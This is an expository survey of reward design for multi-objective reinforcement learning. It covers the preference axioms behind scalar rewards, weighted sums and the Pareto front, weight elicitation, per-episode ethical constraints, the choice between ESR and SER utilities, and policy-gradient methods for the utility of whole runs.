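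Pitis proves that if a preference satisfies his axioms and has an optimal policy, then for any fixed discount there is a reward that keeps that policy optimal and gives it the right value. That reward may rank the inferior policies incorrectly. A fixed discount is therefore enough for a designer who only needs the optimal policy, but a designer who expects training to stop short of it has a reason to let the discount vary.

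Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, return to comparing runs and need only one axiom beyond the classical four. This axiom, memorylessness, requires that what has already happened never changes a person's ranking of what may come next. Together, the five axioms imply that each step has a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. An undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger axiom, additivity. Additivity implies that if some parts of a run are already fixed, the person can ignore them and optimise each remaining part separately.

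Bowling and colleagues prove that temporal γ-indifference is equivalent to memorylessness if γ may exceed 1, and to additivity if γ is always 1. The designer can therefore ask the fifth question in a much easier form: "Would anything that has already happened change your choice about what comes next?"

### From a failed axiom to a formulation

Each axiom that fails points to a different remedy:

| Failed axiom | A preference that fails it | What to try |
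|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The council ranks plans only when all members agree | Compute a set of policies and let people choose later |
| Transitivity | Majority votes go round in a circle | Ask the person to revise the preference |
| Independence | The mine owner wants the smaller average to be as large as possible | A utility of averages (SER) or a constraint |
| Continuity | No amount of electricity justifies any extra chance of a flood | Strict priority |
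| Temporal γ-indifference | The night pump should differ from the day pump | Memory, through an augmented state or a utility of whole runs (ESR) |

The remedy for a preference that violates continuity uses a theorem by Melvin Hausner, who dropped that axiom in 1953 and obtained several utilities in strict order of priority instead of one.

One preference can fail several axioms. Suppose the mine owner wants as much as possible of objective 1, provided that the average of objective 2 is at least 4. The owner prefers B, worth (4, 4), to A, worth (10, 0), because only B meets the limit. Mixing each half and half with C, worth (0, 10), gives (2, 7) for B and (5, 5) for A. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the owner now prefers A's mixture, which has more of objective 1. This reversal violates independence.

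Continuity fails too. The owner ranks B above C, because both meet the limit and B has more of objective 1, and ranks C above A. But mixing even a little of A into B breaks the limit, so every such mixture ranks below C. Bowling and colleagues also claim that constraints can violate both axioms. Their two examples are inconsistent, because the one for continuity treats a history as outside the limit and the one for independence needs the same history to be inside it, but the mine example shows that their claim is correct.

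A failure of independence and a need for memory are easy to confuse. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between receiving 0 and receiving 1. It is judged on its average total, minus a penalty for variance. If the penalty is large, the agent should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. A policy without memory cannot do this. They attribute the problem to temporal γ-indifference and recommend recording the past in the state.

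Recording the first reward lets a scalar reward make this policy optimal. But no amount of memory lets a scalar reward rank all policies correctly, because the goal also violates independence. Suppose the score is the average minus three times the variance. A certain total of 1 scores 1 and a certain total of 0 scores 0, so the first is better. Mixing each half and half with a certain 0 turns the first into an even chance of 1 or 0, with an average of 0.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of −0.25. The second still scores 0, so it is now better.

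A failed axiom also doesn't rule out a scalar reward in a particular environment. The axioms cover every conceivable lottery, but an environment may offer only a few of them, as when the mine owner has to pick a site outright.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Some preferences fail the fifth question even though each objective, taken alone, passes all five. Suppose a person gives two objectives equal weight but discounts the first by 0.5 per step and the second by 0.9. The person prefers one unit of the first objective now, worth 1, to 0.8 units of the second one step later, worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If both are delayed by one more step, the first is worth 0.5 and the second 0.8 × 0.9² = 0.648, so the person prefers the second.

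A single Markovian reward with one discount cannot represent this flip. The delay is the same idle step for both options, so it adds the same reward to each and multiplies the rest by the same γ, which leaves their order unchanged. This holds even if γ varies from step to step, because both options still begin with the same step. Two components can represent the flip if each has its own discount. After *k* idle steps, the first option is worth 0.5^*k* and the second 0.72 × 0.9^*k*, and neither their sum nor their difference shrinks by a constant factor per step.

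Reversals like this are familiar from human behaviour. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows how badly this can end. Each day an agent can play, which gives 0.5 with a discount of 0.5, or work, which gives 0.3 with a discount of 0.9. Adding the two discounted returns gives:

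| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent makes the same calculation, so it plays again. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst plan in the table. Two components represent today's preference correctly, but they don't make an agent that recalculates every day carry out today's plan.

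Pitis proves that no Markovian combination avoids the problem in general. He assumes that the objectives and the combination each satisfy the four classical axioms and dynamic consistency, which requires that today's ranking of tomorrow's options match tomorrow's ranking. He also assumes that the combination is indifferent whenever every objective is, that each objective counts for something, and that the method works for any objectives. If two policies tie on play but differ on work, only work separates them, so the combination must discount the difference by 0.9. If they tie on work but differ on play, it must discount by 0.5, and no single discount can equal both. If the objectives share a discount, this contradiction doesn't arise and a weighted sum of their rewards works.

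His solution is to let the weights depend on the past by multiplying each objective's weight by its own discount after every step. After one day of play, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. In general, tracking the weights adds only one number per objective to the state. When the discounts are fixed, as they are here, the state only needs to include the number of steps taken, *k*. The designer can then set the reward after *k* steps to (0.5/0.9)^*k* times the play reward plus the full work reward, and discount the total by 0.9 per step. This is an ordinary scalar reward on a slightly larger state.

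But it gives whoever set the weights on the first day control over every later day. After ten days, play counts for about 0.3% as much as work, so the agent practically never plays again, even if its users come to want it to. Pitis considers this a strong argument against applying dynamic consistency over long periods. His compromise lets the influence of past weights fade. In one example, the users gradually come to value an occasional day of play. An agent that ignores past weights plays for the first five days, and its behaviour is worth 2.635 by the first day's standards. If past weights keep 90% of their influence at each step, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. The later users get their occasional play, and the first day's user gets only 0.095 less than the maximum of 3.200.

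### Whether the axioms are requirements of rationality

When someone's preference violates an axiom, the person may be mistaken, or the axiom may exclude a reasonable preference. Transitivity is the easiest axiom to defend. Bowling and colleagues maintain that no coherent goal can involve a cycle, and an agent with cyclical preferences has no best option among those in the cycle. They also argue that the well-known evidence of people violating the axioms is about how people behave, and that a person can pursue a rational goal in an irrational way.

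Independence is harder to settle. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that someone has already tossed the coin but not revealed the result. Your choice makes no difference if the coin landed on the third thing, and otherwise you should want whichever option you originally preferred. A puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais challenges this defense. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with an 89% chance of nothing produces the second choice. Independence therefore forbids this pair of answers.

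The mine owner has another reply to the coin argument. If the choice recurs every week, a half-and-half policy supplies both clients over the year, so what happens in the other half of the weeks is relevant. But if the owner scores the totals for each year and compares lotteries over years, the owner is using ESR and no longer violates independence. An owner who makes a single choice and still cares about the average does reject the axiom, perhaps because a coin toss gives both clients a fair chance.

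In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare a reward to a sentence and the preference it expresses to the sentence's meaning. The rules for combining rewards into a value then determine which preferences a reward can express. They say researchers arguably chose these rules to make values easy to compute, and they leave open which axioms goals ought to satisfy. Pitis built on the classical axioms but likewise declined to argue for most of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that designers learn what the axioms require, so that they know what they might be giving up when they write down a reward. Completeness, for example, rules out any goal that treats two values as impossible to compare.

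In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show that weaker axioms still allow an agent to find a best policy, which undercuts convenience as a reason to assume the stronger ones. They study agents that learn from people's comparisons, as language models do, where theorists usually assume that a hidden reward underlies those comparisons. They keep completeness and transitivity but drop continuity and temporal γ-indifference. They replace independence with the weaker requirement that mixing two lotteries with the same third one never reverses a preference, though it may turn it into a tie.

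They prove that these conditions guarantee a deterministic optimal policy when runs have limited length and policies may use the whole history. An agent can find this policy by working backwards from the last step and choosing, at each point, the action that leads to the best lottery. Strict priority meets the conditions. So does a preference that ranks every lottery with any chance of disaster below every lottery with none, ranks the risky ones only by their chance of disaster, and ranks the safe ones by expected utility. Both preferences therefore have optimal policies, even though no scalar reward can express either one.

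A preference can be complete and transitive and still have no optimal policy, which Colaço Carr and colleagues define as a policy that is best at every point. They construct a preference under which an action is good if the run is certain to begin in a particular way and bad if it might not. The policies that are best as judged from the start avoid that action everywhere. Once the run has begun in the specified way, however, the best plan takes the action, so no policy is best at every point.

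The guarantee doesn't cover constraints, because they can reverse a preference between mixtures, as they did at the mine. With the limit of 4 on objective 2, the owner's best policy is to choose randomly between A, with probability 0.6, and C, with probability 0.4. This gives (6, 4), while the best single site, B, gives (4, 4). The theorem doesn't cover the divided council either, because its preference isn't complete. There may be many policies that the council ranks below no other, but none that it ranks at least as high as every other.

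## Using a weighted sum, and what it leaves out

In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) use the weighted sum, which they describe as the common setting in the field. Researchers choose it mainly because it turns a problem with several objectives into an ordinary MDP.

Suppose the dam's operator decides that a unit of water is worth half a unit of electricity. Starting from a high lake, the waiting policy is worth (12, 0) and the trickling policy (11, 3), so they score 12 and 11 + 0.5 × 3 = 12.5. The operator can also apply the weights to each day's reward before any training. A trickle day then pays 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5, so L = 2.5 + 0.5L, which gives L = 5 and H = 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 12.5. The two calculations agree because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations:

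**w** · E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …] = E[**w** · **r**₁ + γ(**w** · **r**₂) + …]

where **w** is the list of weights and **w** · **r** is the weighted sum of the rewards at one step. The right-hand side is the value of a policy in an MDP with one reward. Ordinary algorithms therefore work unchanged, their convergence guarantees still hold, and some deterministic stationary policy is optimal. The same equation makes SER and ESR equal, so the designer doesn't have to choose between them.

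### Policies that no weights select

Let *w* be the weight on the mine owner's first objective and 1 − *w* the weight on the second. The table adds a fourth site, D, to the three from before:

| Policy | Value vector | Score | *w* = 0.3 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10*w* | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | (0, 10) | 10(1 − *w*) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| D | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

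Without D, site B never wins, because either A or C always scores at least 5. As *w* rises, the choice switches from C to A at 0.5. If D replaces B as the compromise, D wins for every *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

B loses because the coin toss between A and C, worth (5, 5), beats it on both objectives. The toss therefore outscores B under any positive weights, and since its score is the average of A's and C's, at least one of them must outscore B too. The same argument rules out every policy that some mixture of other policies beats on all objectives. Geometrically, a weighted sum can select only policies on the upper-right edge of the convex hull of the value vectors. D is a corner of that edge, and B lies below it.

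Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, treated this as a fundamental limitation. They argued that algorithms should approximate the whole Pareto front and provided three test problems with known fronts.

Dents also appear in problems with many steps. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) gives an example with two states. The agent can earn (1, 5) or (5, 1) in the starting state, and (10, 1) or (5, 2) in the other. Whatever it does, it has an even chance of changing state at each step. With γ = 0.5, the expected discounted number of visits is 1.5 to the starting state and 0.5 to the other. The four deterministic stationary policies are therefore worth (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). None of them dominates another, yet no choice of weights makes (10,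 2.5) the best. Choosing the policy worth (6.5, 8) with probability 0.4 and the one worth (12.5, 2) with probability 0.6 gives an expected value of (10.1, 4.4), which is better than (10, 2.5) on both objectives.

### What random policies change

Random policies such as the coin toss fill in the dent around B. Lu and colleagues prove that in any discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions, the value vectors of all stationary policies from a given start form a convex set, as long as the policies may randomise. A convex set has no dents, so every Pareto-optimal value is optimal for some weights.

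The agent can get the average of two policies' values by randomising at each step. For example, an operator who releases a trickle on 5/9 of the days when the lake is low gets exactly (11.5, 1.5), the midpoint between the waiting and trickling policies. The fraction is more than half because waiting can refill the lake, which leaves fewer low-lake decisions to make. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, researchers on constrained MDPs had already shown that visit frequencies form a convex set, which implies the result for values.

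But a policy can be optimal for some weights without being the one that training finds. With a weight of 1 on electricity and 1/3 on water, the midpoint scores 11.5 + 0.5 = 12. Waiting and trickling also score 12, as does every mixture of them. If the weight on water is slightly higher, only trickling is optimal, and if it is slightly lower, only waiting is. So no weights make the midpoint the only optimum. Chen and colleagues cite the theorem as showing that training with a weighted sum can achieve any point on the Pareto front, but they don't mention these ties.

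Lu and colleagues identify two practical obstacles. Most reinforcement learning algorithms tend to produce deterministic policies, which reach only the corners of the front. An algorithm that produces randomised policies can reach the points between corners only with exactly the right weights, and even then it may return any of the policies that tie under those weights.

To fix this, they add a bonus for randomness to every component of the reward. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, so it curves downward everywhere by at least some minimum amount. They use entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the flat parts of the front outward, so each set of positive weights has one best value vector, and a small change in the weights moves that vector only slightly.

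At the mine with sites A, B and C, a bonus of α times the entropy makes the best policy choose each site with probability proportional to e^(score/α). With α = 1 and *w* = 0.5, it picks A and C 42% of the time each and B 16% of the time, for an average of about (4.8, 4.8). Raising *w* to 0.55 shifts the average to about (6.8, 2.9), whereas a plain weighted sum would already choose only A, for (10, 0). However, the agent sometimes picks B, and the owner would be better off if it never did. A larger bonus lowers the agent's average score further. With α = 10, an owner who cares only about objective 1 gets an average of 6.4 instead of 10.

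Lu and colleagues tested an algorithm with this bonus on four simulated walking and running robots, with five training runs for each. It scored higher than two earlier weighted-sum methods and varied less between runs. On one robot, they varied the strength of the bonus. Stronger bonuses sped up training, but the largest one lowered the final score. They measured performance by the average weighted score over random weights, and a method can do well on this measure using only corner policies. The experiments therefore show that training became more stable, but not that users can obtain a particular compromise.

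### Weights as exchange rates

A weight is an exchange rate between two units. If a cubic metre of water has a weight of 0.5, a litre must have a weight of 0.0005 to express the same preference. Equal weights therefore don't mean that two objectives are equally important. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how policies are ranked, so a problem with three objectives has only two weights to settle.

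In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) recommend deciding what to measure before setting any weights. The designer lists the objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a route planner, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, so one measurement, the trip's duration in seconds, can replace them. Rewarding all three would count the same delay more than once.

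The rewards in a weighted sum can be non-linear. If only severe braking bothers passengers, the designer can reward each step without braking above some threshold, then give that reward a fixed weight. This works when the discomfort comes from individual steps, but not when the value of a reward depends on the total so far.

Designers who don't know the right weights often try several at equal intervals, but equal intervals rarely produce evenly spaced results. In the two-state example from Lu and colleagues, take the eleven weights 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 for the first objective:

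| Weight on objective 1 | Best deterministic policy |
|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | (4, 8.5) |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | (6.5, 8) |
| 0.5 | (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) tie |
| 0.6 to 1 | (12.5, 2) |

Eleven training runs find only three policies. The weights at which the selected policy changes also depend on the units. If the designer measures objective 2 in units a tenth of the size, its values become ten times larger, and the selected policy changes at weights of about 0.67 and 0.91 instead of 0.17 and 0.5. The problem is the same, but seven of the eleven weights now select the policy worth (4, 8.5) in the original units.

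*The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best achievable score is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights. For the mine without D, the graph of this function is a V with its lowest point at *w* = 0.5, where the best choice switches. Each straight piece corresponds to one value vector, so further runs with weights from the same piece find nothing new. Algorithms that search for a set of policies use this shape to decide which weights to try next.

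### Finding the weights by asking for comparisons

People who cannot name an exchange rate may still know which of two outcomes they prefer. Shi and Knox turn each answer into a limit on the weights. Suppose a mine owner prefers (10, 0) to (0, 10). Then 10*w* ≥ 10(1 − *w*), so *w* is at least 0.5. If the same owner prefers (4, 5) to (5, 2), then 4*w* + 5(1 − *w*) ≥ 5*w* + 2(1 − *w*), so *w* is at most 0.75. These two answers reduce the range of *w* to a quarter of its original size, and eight more well-chosen questions would reduce it to about a thousandth.

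With more objectives, the possible weights form a many-sided region, and each answer rules out part of it. The method uses made-up pairs of outcomes whose dividing plane passes near the middle of the region, so that either answer removes a large part. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of objectives, and only logarithmically with the precision the designer wants. Shi and Knox prove this using known results in convex optimisation, but they report no experiments with people. Because every question is hypothetical, Roijers and colleagues' objection that people find hypothetical trade-offs hard to judge applies here.

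The method chooses questions about weights that are still possible, so some weights always fit the answer. The answers therefore never contradict one another, which Shi and Knox count as an advantage. But if the person makes a mistake, the method may discard the right weights and never return to them.

It also cannot show that no weights are right. The owner who wants the smaller total to be as large as possible is indifferent between (10, 0) and (0, 10), which suggests *w* = 0.5. Training with that weight leads to A or C, the sites this owner likes least. Two more questions would have exposed the problem, because the owner prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0), which requires *w* to be at most 0.4, and to (0, 10), which requires *w* to be at least 0.6. A designer who suspects that a preference isn't a weighted sum should ask some questions whose answers could conflict.

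### Finding the smallest weight that guarantees a behaviour

Sometimes the designer knows what the agent must do and only needs a weight that produces that behavior. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, calculate such a weight for agents that have a task and must also behave ethically. The vector reward has one component for the task, one that penalizes breaking norms and one that rewards praiseworthy actions. They call a policy ethical if it achieves the highest possible value on each of the last two, and they want the ethical policy that does best at the task.

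They prove that if an ethical policy exists, some weight on the ethical rewards is large enough that every optimal policy is of the desired kind. An unethical policy may do better at the task, but it always falls short on the ethical rewards, so the designer can raise the ethical weight until the shortfall outweighs the gain. Because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, a single weight can be large enough to do this for every unethical one.

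Suppose the dam operator must give the farmers as much water as possible. Waiting gives up 3 units of water to gain 1 of electricity, so any weight on water above 1/3 makes trickling the better policy. In a larger problem, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues first compute the policies that are optimal for at least one ethical weight. They pick out the ethical policies, then solve a set of linear inequalities to find a weight that makes these score higher than the rest from every state. According to *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), they use the smallest sufficient weight to interfere as little as possible with how the agent learns its task.

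The condition that an ethical policy exists requires a single policy that is best on both norms and praiseworthy actions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare this condition to the principle that "ought" implies "can", but it is stronger than it sounds. If a robot can rescue someone only by entering a forbidden area, there may be no such policy, and the theorem then doesn't apply. This conflict cannot arise with only one ethical reward, as in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022).

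The guarantee also covers only optimal policies. With a weight of 0.34 on water, trickling scores 12.02 and waiting scores 12, so an agent within 0.2% of the optimum might still leave the farmers without water. A larger weight gives a safer margin. At a weight of 1, the scores are 14 and 12. But using very large weights to approximate strict priority causes its own training problems.

The calculation requires the designer to know the environment and solve it for a range of weights. For a version with several agents, Rodriguez-Soto, Marchesini and colleagues (2024) say the exact method works only on small problems and propose a deep-learning extension.

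### When a weighted sum is enough

A weighted sum suits a preference with a constant exchange rate, meaning that an extra unit of one objective is always worth the same amount of another. A city that pays a market price for pollution credits has such a preference. To use a weighted sum, the designer must also know the rate before training, accept that the agent will probably end up at a corner of the Pareto front, and care only about averages over many runs.

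Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much a focus on averages misses. They trained agents to play Craftax, a survival game in which harmless animals are an easy source of food. An agent with no penalty for killing them scored 37.1 and killed at least one in 95% of its runs. The other agents received a separate negative reward for each kill. One group used a fixed weight on that reward, another adjusted the weight during training to meet a limit on average kills, and a third used a non-linear utility that tolerates one kill per run.

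| Method | Average score | Runs with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |
| Adjusted weight | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Non-linear utility | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |

Singh and colleagues emphasise the contrast between the fixed weight and the non-linear utility, and consider the comparison generous to the fixed weight because its score is higher. But the fixed-weight agents also killed nearly twice as often on average, which explains at least part of the difference in their worst runs. The adjusted weight is a fairer comparison because its score and average number of kills are almost the same as those of the non-linear utility, and the difference in worst runs is then small. The difference was much larger in a second task, which limited how much wood the agent could harvest. At similar scores, 55% of runs with an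 adjusted weight had more than one violation, compared with 10% for the non-linear utility. However, each setting had only three training runs, and one on the wood task collapsed.

These differences matter when a good run can't make up for a bad one. Singh and colleagues accept averages as the right target for a power or bandwidth budget, where using less at one time offsets using more at another. But if an animal dies in one run, keeping one alive in the next doesn't make up for the death.

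A weighted sum may still be adequate for harms of this kind if the designer wants almost none of them. Average harm in the worst tenth of runs cannot exceed ten times the overall average, so a weight that brings the overall average close to zero also limits the harm in the worst runs. In the Craftax experiments, the strictest fixed weights nearly eliminated the killing and scored 30.9 to 31.0, about the same as the strictest non-linear utility.

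## Using a non-linear utility, and choosing when to apply it

When no weighted sum fits a preference, the designer can write a non-linear utility function *u*, such as the smaller of two totals. The formula alone doesn't define the problem, because the designer must also decide what to apply it to:

| Apply *u* to | The agent maximises |
|---|---|
| Each step's reward | E[*u*(**r**₁) + γ*u*(**r**₂) + γ²*u*(**r**₃) + …] |
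| Each run's return (ESR) | E[*u*(**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …)] |
| The average return (SER) | *u*(E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + …]) |

If *u* is a weighted sum, all three give the same answer. Otherwise they can disagree, as in the mine example. If *u* is instead the smaller component, site B, worth (4, 4), scores 4 under both ESR and SER. A coin toss between A, worth (10, 0), and C, worth (0, 10), averages (5, 5), so it scores 5 under SER. But it scores 0 under ESR, because every run leaves one objective at 0.

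Per-step utility differs from ESR only when a run has several steps. Suppose the owner picks a site on each of two days, without discounting:

| Plan | Per-step | ESR | SER |
|---|---|---|---|
| B on both days | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A, then C | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Toss a coin once, then A on both days or C on both days | 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the utility is applied at each step, every day has to be balanced. Under ESR, one day can make up for another within a run, and under SER, one run can also make up for another.

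### Matching the utility to the decision

*It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) matches each option to a timescale. It uses car collisions to illustrate per-step utility. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of an impact, and many gentle bumps are less harmful than one crash, so the utility should apply to each impact before summing. ESR suits a patient who will go through a treatment only once. SER suits a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about its average power use, throughput and delay.

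Either SER or ESR can suit a task that is repeated many times. *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Rodriguez-Soto, 2026) uses a daily commute as an example of SER, because the commuter wants a low average travel time over months or years. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for the Expected Utility of the Return* (Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2018) uses commuting as an example of ESR, because someone whose trips are quick and comfortable on some days and long and miserable on others may be less happy than the average trip suggests. Each account fits some commuters, so the designer has to find out whether a good day makes up for a bad one.

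Some decisions involve two timescales. In radiation therapy, for example, each session must spare the surrounding organs, while the total dose over all sessions must kill the tumour.

### Why the agent may need a memory

The Bellman equations let an ordinary agent ignore the past, because rewards it has already received add the same amount to every option. A non-linear utility breaks this. If **R**⁻ is the return so far and **R**⁺ is the return still to come, then in general

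max E[*u*(**R**⁻ + **R**⁺)] ≠ *u*(**R**⁻) + max E[*u*(**R**⁺)]

where each maximum is over the policies the agent could follow from now on.

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example. The first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between a reward of (4, 0) and one of (0, 4), and the run ends. Under ESR, the utility is the smaller of the two objectives' totals. An agent that remembers its first reward can choose the other one, so it finishes with (4, 4) and scores 4 every time. An agent that sees only the state doesn't know which reward it received first. Whatever it chooses, half its runs on average end with (8, 0) or (0, 8) and score 0, so its average score is 2.

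The usual remedy is to add the accumulated rewards to the state. Vamplew and Foale note that the agent doesn't need this if it always reaches a given state with the same accumulated reward. They include fully deterministic environments here, but in those the accumulated reward is guaranteed to be the same only if the agent never revisits a state. White's alternating agent is a counterexample because it never leaves its one state.

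Under SER, randomness can replace memory. In the example above, an agent that sees only the state can toss a coin at the second step. Each step then averages (2, 2), so the average return is (4, 4) and the score is 4. The same holds in any discounted problem with finitely many states and actions, because every policy with memory can be matched by a random policy without memory that has the same visit frequencies. White's agent, for example, could get its value of (15.8, 14.2) by choosing the first action with probability 0.526 at every step. An SER agent therefore needs memory only if the designer rules out random policies.

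### Rewards after deployment

An agent with one scalar reward no longer needs that reward once training ends, because its policy depends only on the state. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent with an augmented state must keep adding up its rewards to choose its actions, even after it has stopped learning.

Computing rewards after training is no problem in a video game, where the program that computed them in training is still running. It can be a serious obstacle for a robot, because researchers who train robots to fold clothes or open doors may need thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers to compute the rewards. A robot trained with a scalar reward needs this equipment only during training, but one with an augmented state needs it afterwards too. If a reward sensor then fails, the robot can no longer follow its policy, even if it can still see its surroundings.

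Vamplew and Foale's solution is a reward model that predicts the reward vector from the state, action and next state. It is much easier to train than a model that infers a person's preferences, because the true rewards are available as training examples.

However, an agent trained on true rewards can perform poorly if it has to rely on a reward model after training. In the second example, the agent first chooses between the gamble described above and a safe route that always returns (3, 3). If it can see its true rewards, the gamble is better because it leads to a score of 4. But a reward model can only learn the gamble's average reward, (2, 2), so after deployment the agent sees (2, 2) whether it received (4, 0) or (0, 4). It never encountered that total in training, and its average score is 2 whatever it does next. The best policy is now the safe route, which scores 3.

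Vamplew and Foale recommend that a designer who expects the rewards to be unavailable after training use the model's predictions during training as well. This works in their example but is risky if the utility is also computed from the predictions. If the step after the gamble always gave a reward of (2, 2), the predicted total would be (4, 4), so the gamble would appear to score 4 and beat the safe route. The true total would be (6, 2) or (2, 6), either of which scores only 2. The designer should therefore give the policy the predicted rewards as input but compute its score from the true rewards, which are available during training.

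### Why a new per-step reward cannot make an agent cautious

A non-linear utility can express aversion to risk even when there is only one objective. An agent that maximises expected return prefers an even chance of 11 or nothing to a certain 5. If its utility is the square root of the return, the certain 5 has a utility of 2.24 and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66, so the agent takes the 5. A designer might hope to get the same caution by rewriting the reward for each step, which would keep the ordinary algorithms usable.

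Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible. Let G₁ and G₂ be the returns under two Markovian rewards with the same discount factor γ ≥ 0.5. If G₁ and G₂ rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = *b*G₂ + *a*

for some constants *a* and *b*, with *b* positive. An affine change like this only rescales and shifts the return, so it leaves every choice between gambles as it was. No per-step reward can therefore reproduce the exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utilities that economists commonly use to model risk aversion.

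To see why the square root fails, let γ = 0.9 and suppose that each of the first two steps pays 1 or 0 and later steps pay nothing. If the agent missed the first reward, getting the second raises the square root of its return from 0 to 0.95. If it got the first, the second raises the square root from 1 to 1.38, a gain of 0.38. A Markovian reward for the second step has to add the same amount in both cases.

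Taking the square root of each step's reward doesn't help either, because it penalizes rewards that are uneven across steps even when nothing is uncertain. Without discounting, receiving 4 and then 4 would score 2 + 2 = 4, while receiving 9 and then 0 would score 3 + 0 = 3, so the agent would choose a total of 8 over a total of 9.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs its condition on γ, but it does need some condition of that kind. Suppose γ = 0.1 and there are three actions, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Of two runs, the one with the larger reward at the first step where they differ has the higher return, because the gap at that step is at least 0.5 and later rewards, discounted back to that step, can make up at most 0.11. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 leaves the ranking of runs unchanged, even though it isn't an affine change. This exception hardly matters in practice,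 where γ is usually at least 0.9.

A designer who has one reward but wants a cautious agent therefore needs the same tools as a designer with several rewards. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending the utility-based approach to single-objective problems and lists risk-aware learning among the benefits.

### Learning from the utility of whole runs

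Roijers, Steckelmacher and Nowé developed Expected Utility Policy Gradient, which they believed was the first method for ESR. Their example is a cook who must catch fish at a river and then gather wood in a forest before the evening. Each attempt to catch a fish succeeds 10% of the time, each attempt to gather wood succeeds 90%, and walking to the forest takes one step. Grilling a fish takes two pieces of wood, so the utility is the smaller of the number of fish and half the number of pieces of wood, rounded down. With five steps left, a cook who has two fish should leave for the forest, but one who has none should keep fishing for another step or two.

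The algorithm works as follows:

1. A neural network takes in the current state, the time and the rewards accumulated so far, and outputs a probability for each action.
2. The agent completes a run and records what it did and received.
3. It adds up the reward vectors of the whole run and applies *u* to the total.
4. It adjusts the network to make each action it took more likely in the same circumstances, in proportion to that utility.
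5. It discards the run and starts again with the new policy.

The fourth step reduces the loss

L = −Σₜ *u*(**R**⁻ₜ + **R**⁺ₜ) log π(aₜ | sₜ, **R**⁻ₜ, t)

where π is the probability of the chosen action, and **R**⁻ₜ and **R**⁺ₜ are the returns before and from step *t*.

Vamplew and Foale's first example shows why *u* has to be applied to past rewards as well as later ones. Suppose the agent has already received (4, 0) and chooses the action that gives (0, 4). The total is (4, 4), which has a utility of 4, so the agent becomes more likely to choose that action after receiving (4, 0). The other action leads to a utility of 0 and no adjustment. An algorithm that counted only later rewards would apply *u* to (0, 4) or (4, 0), get 0 either way and learn nothing.

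Roijers and colleagues tested the effect of removing each of these components, averaging results over 16 training runs. In the cook's problem, policies given their accumulated rewards as input did much better than those without them. In a randomly generated environment with 100 states and four objectives, this input slowed learning slightly and made little difference to the final result. The important factor there was including past rewards in the utility.

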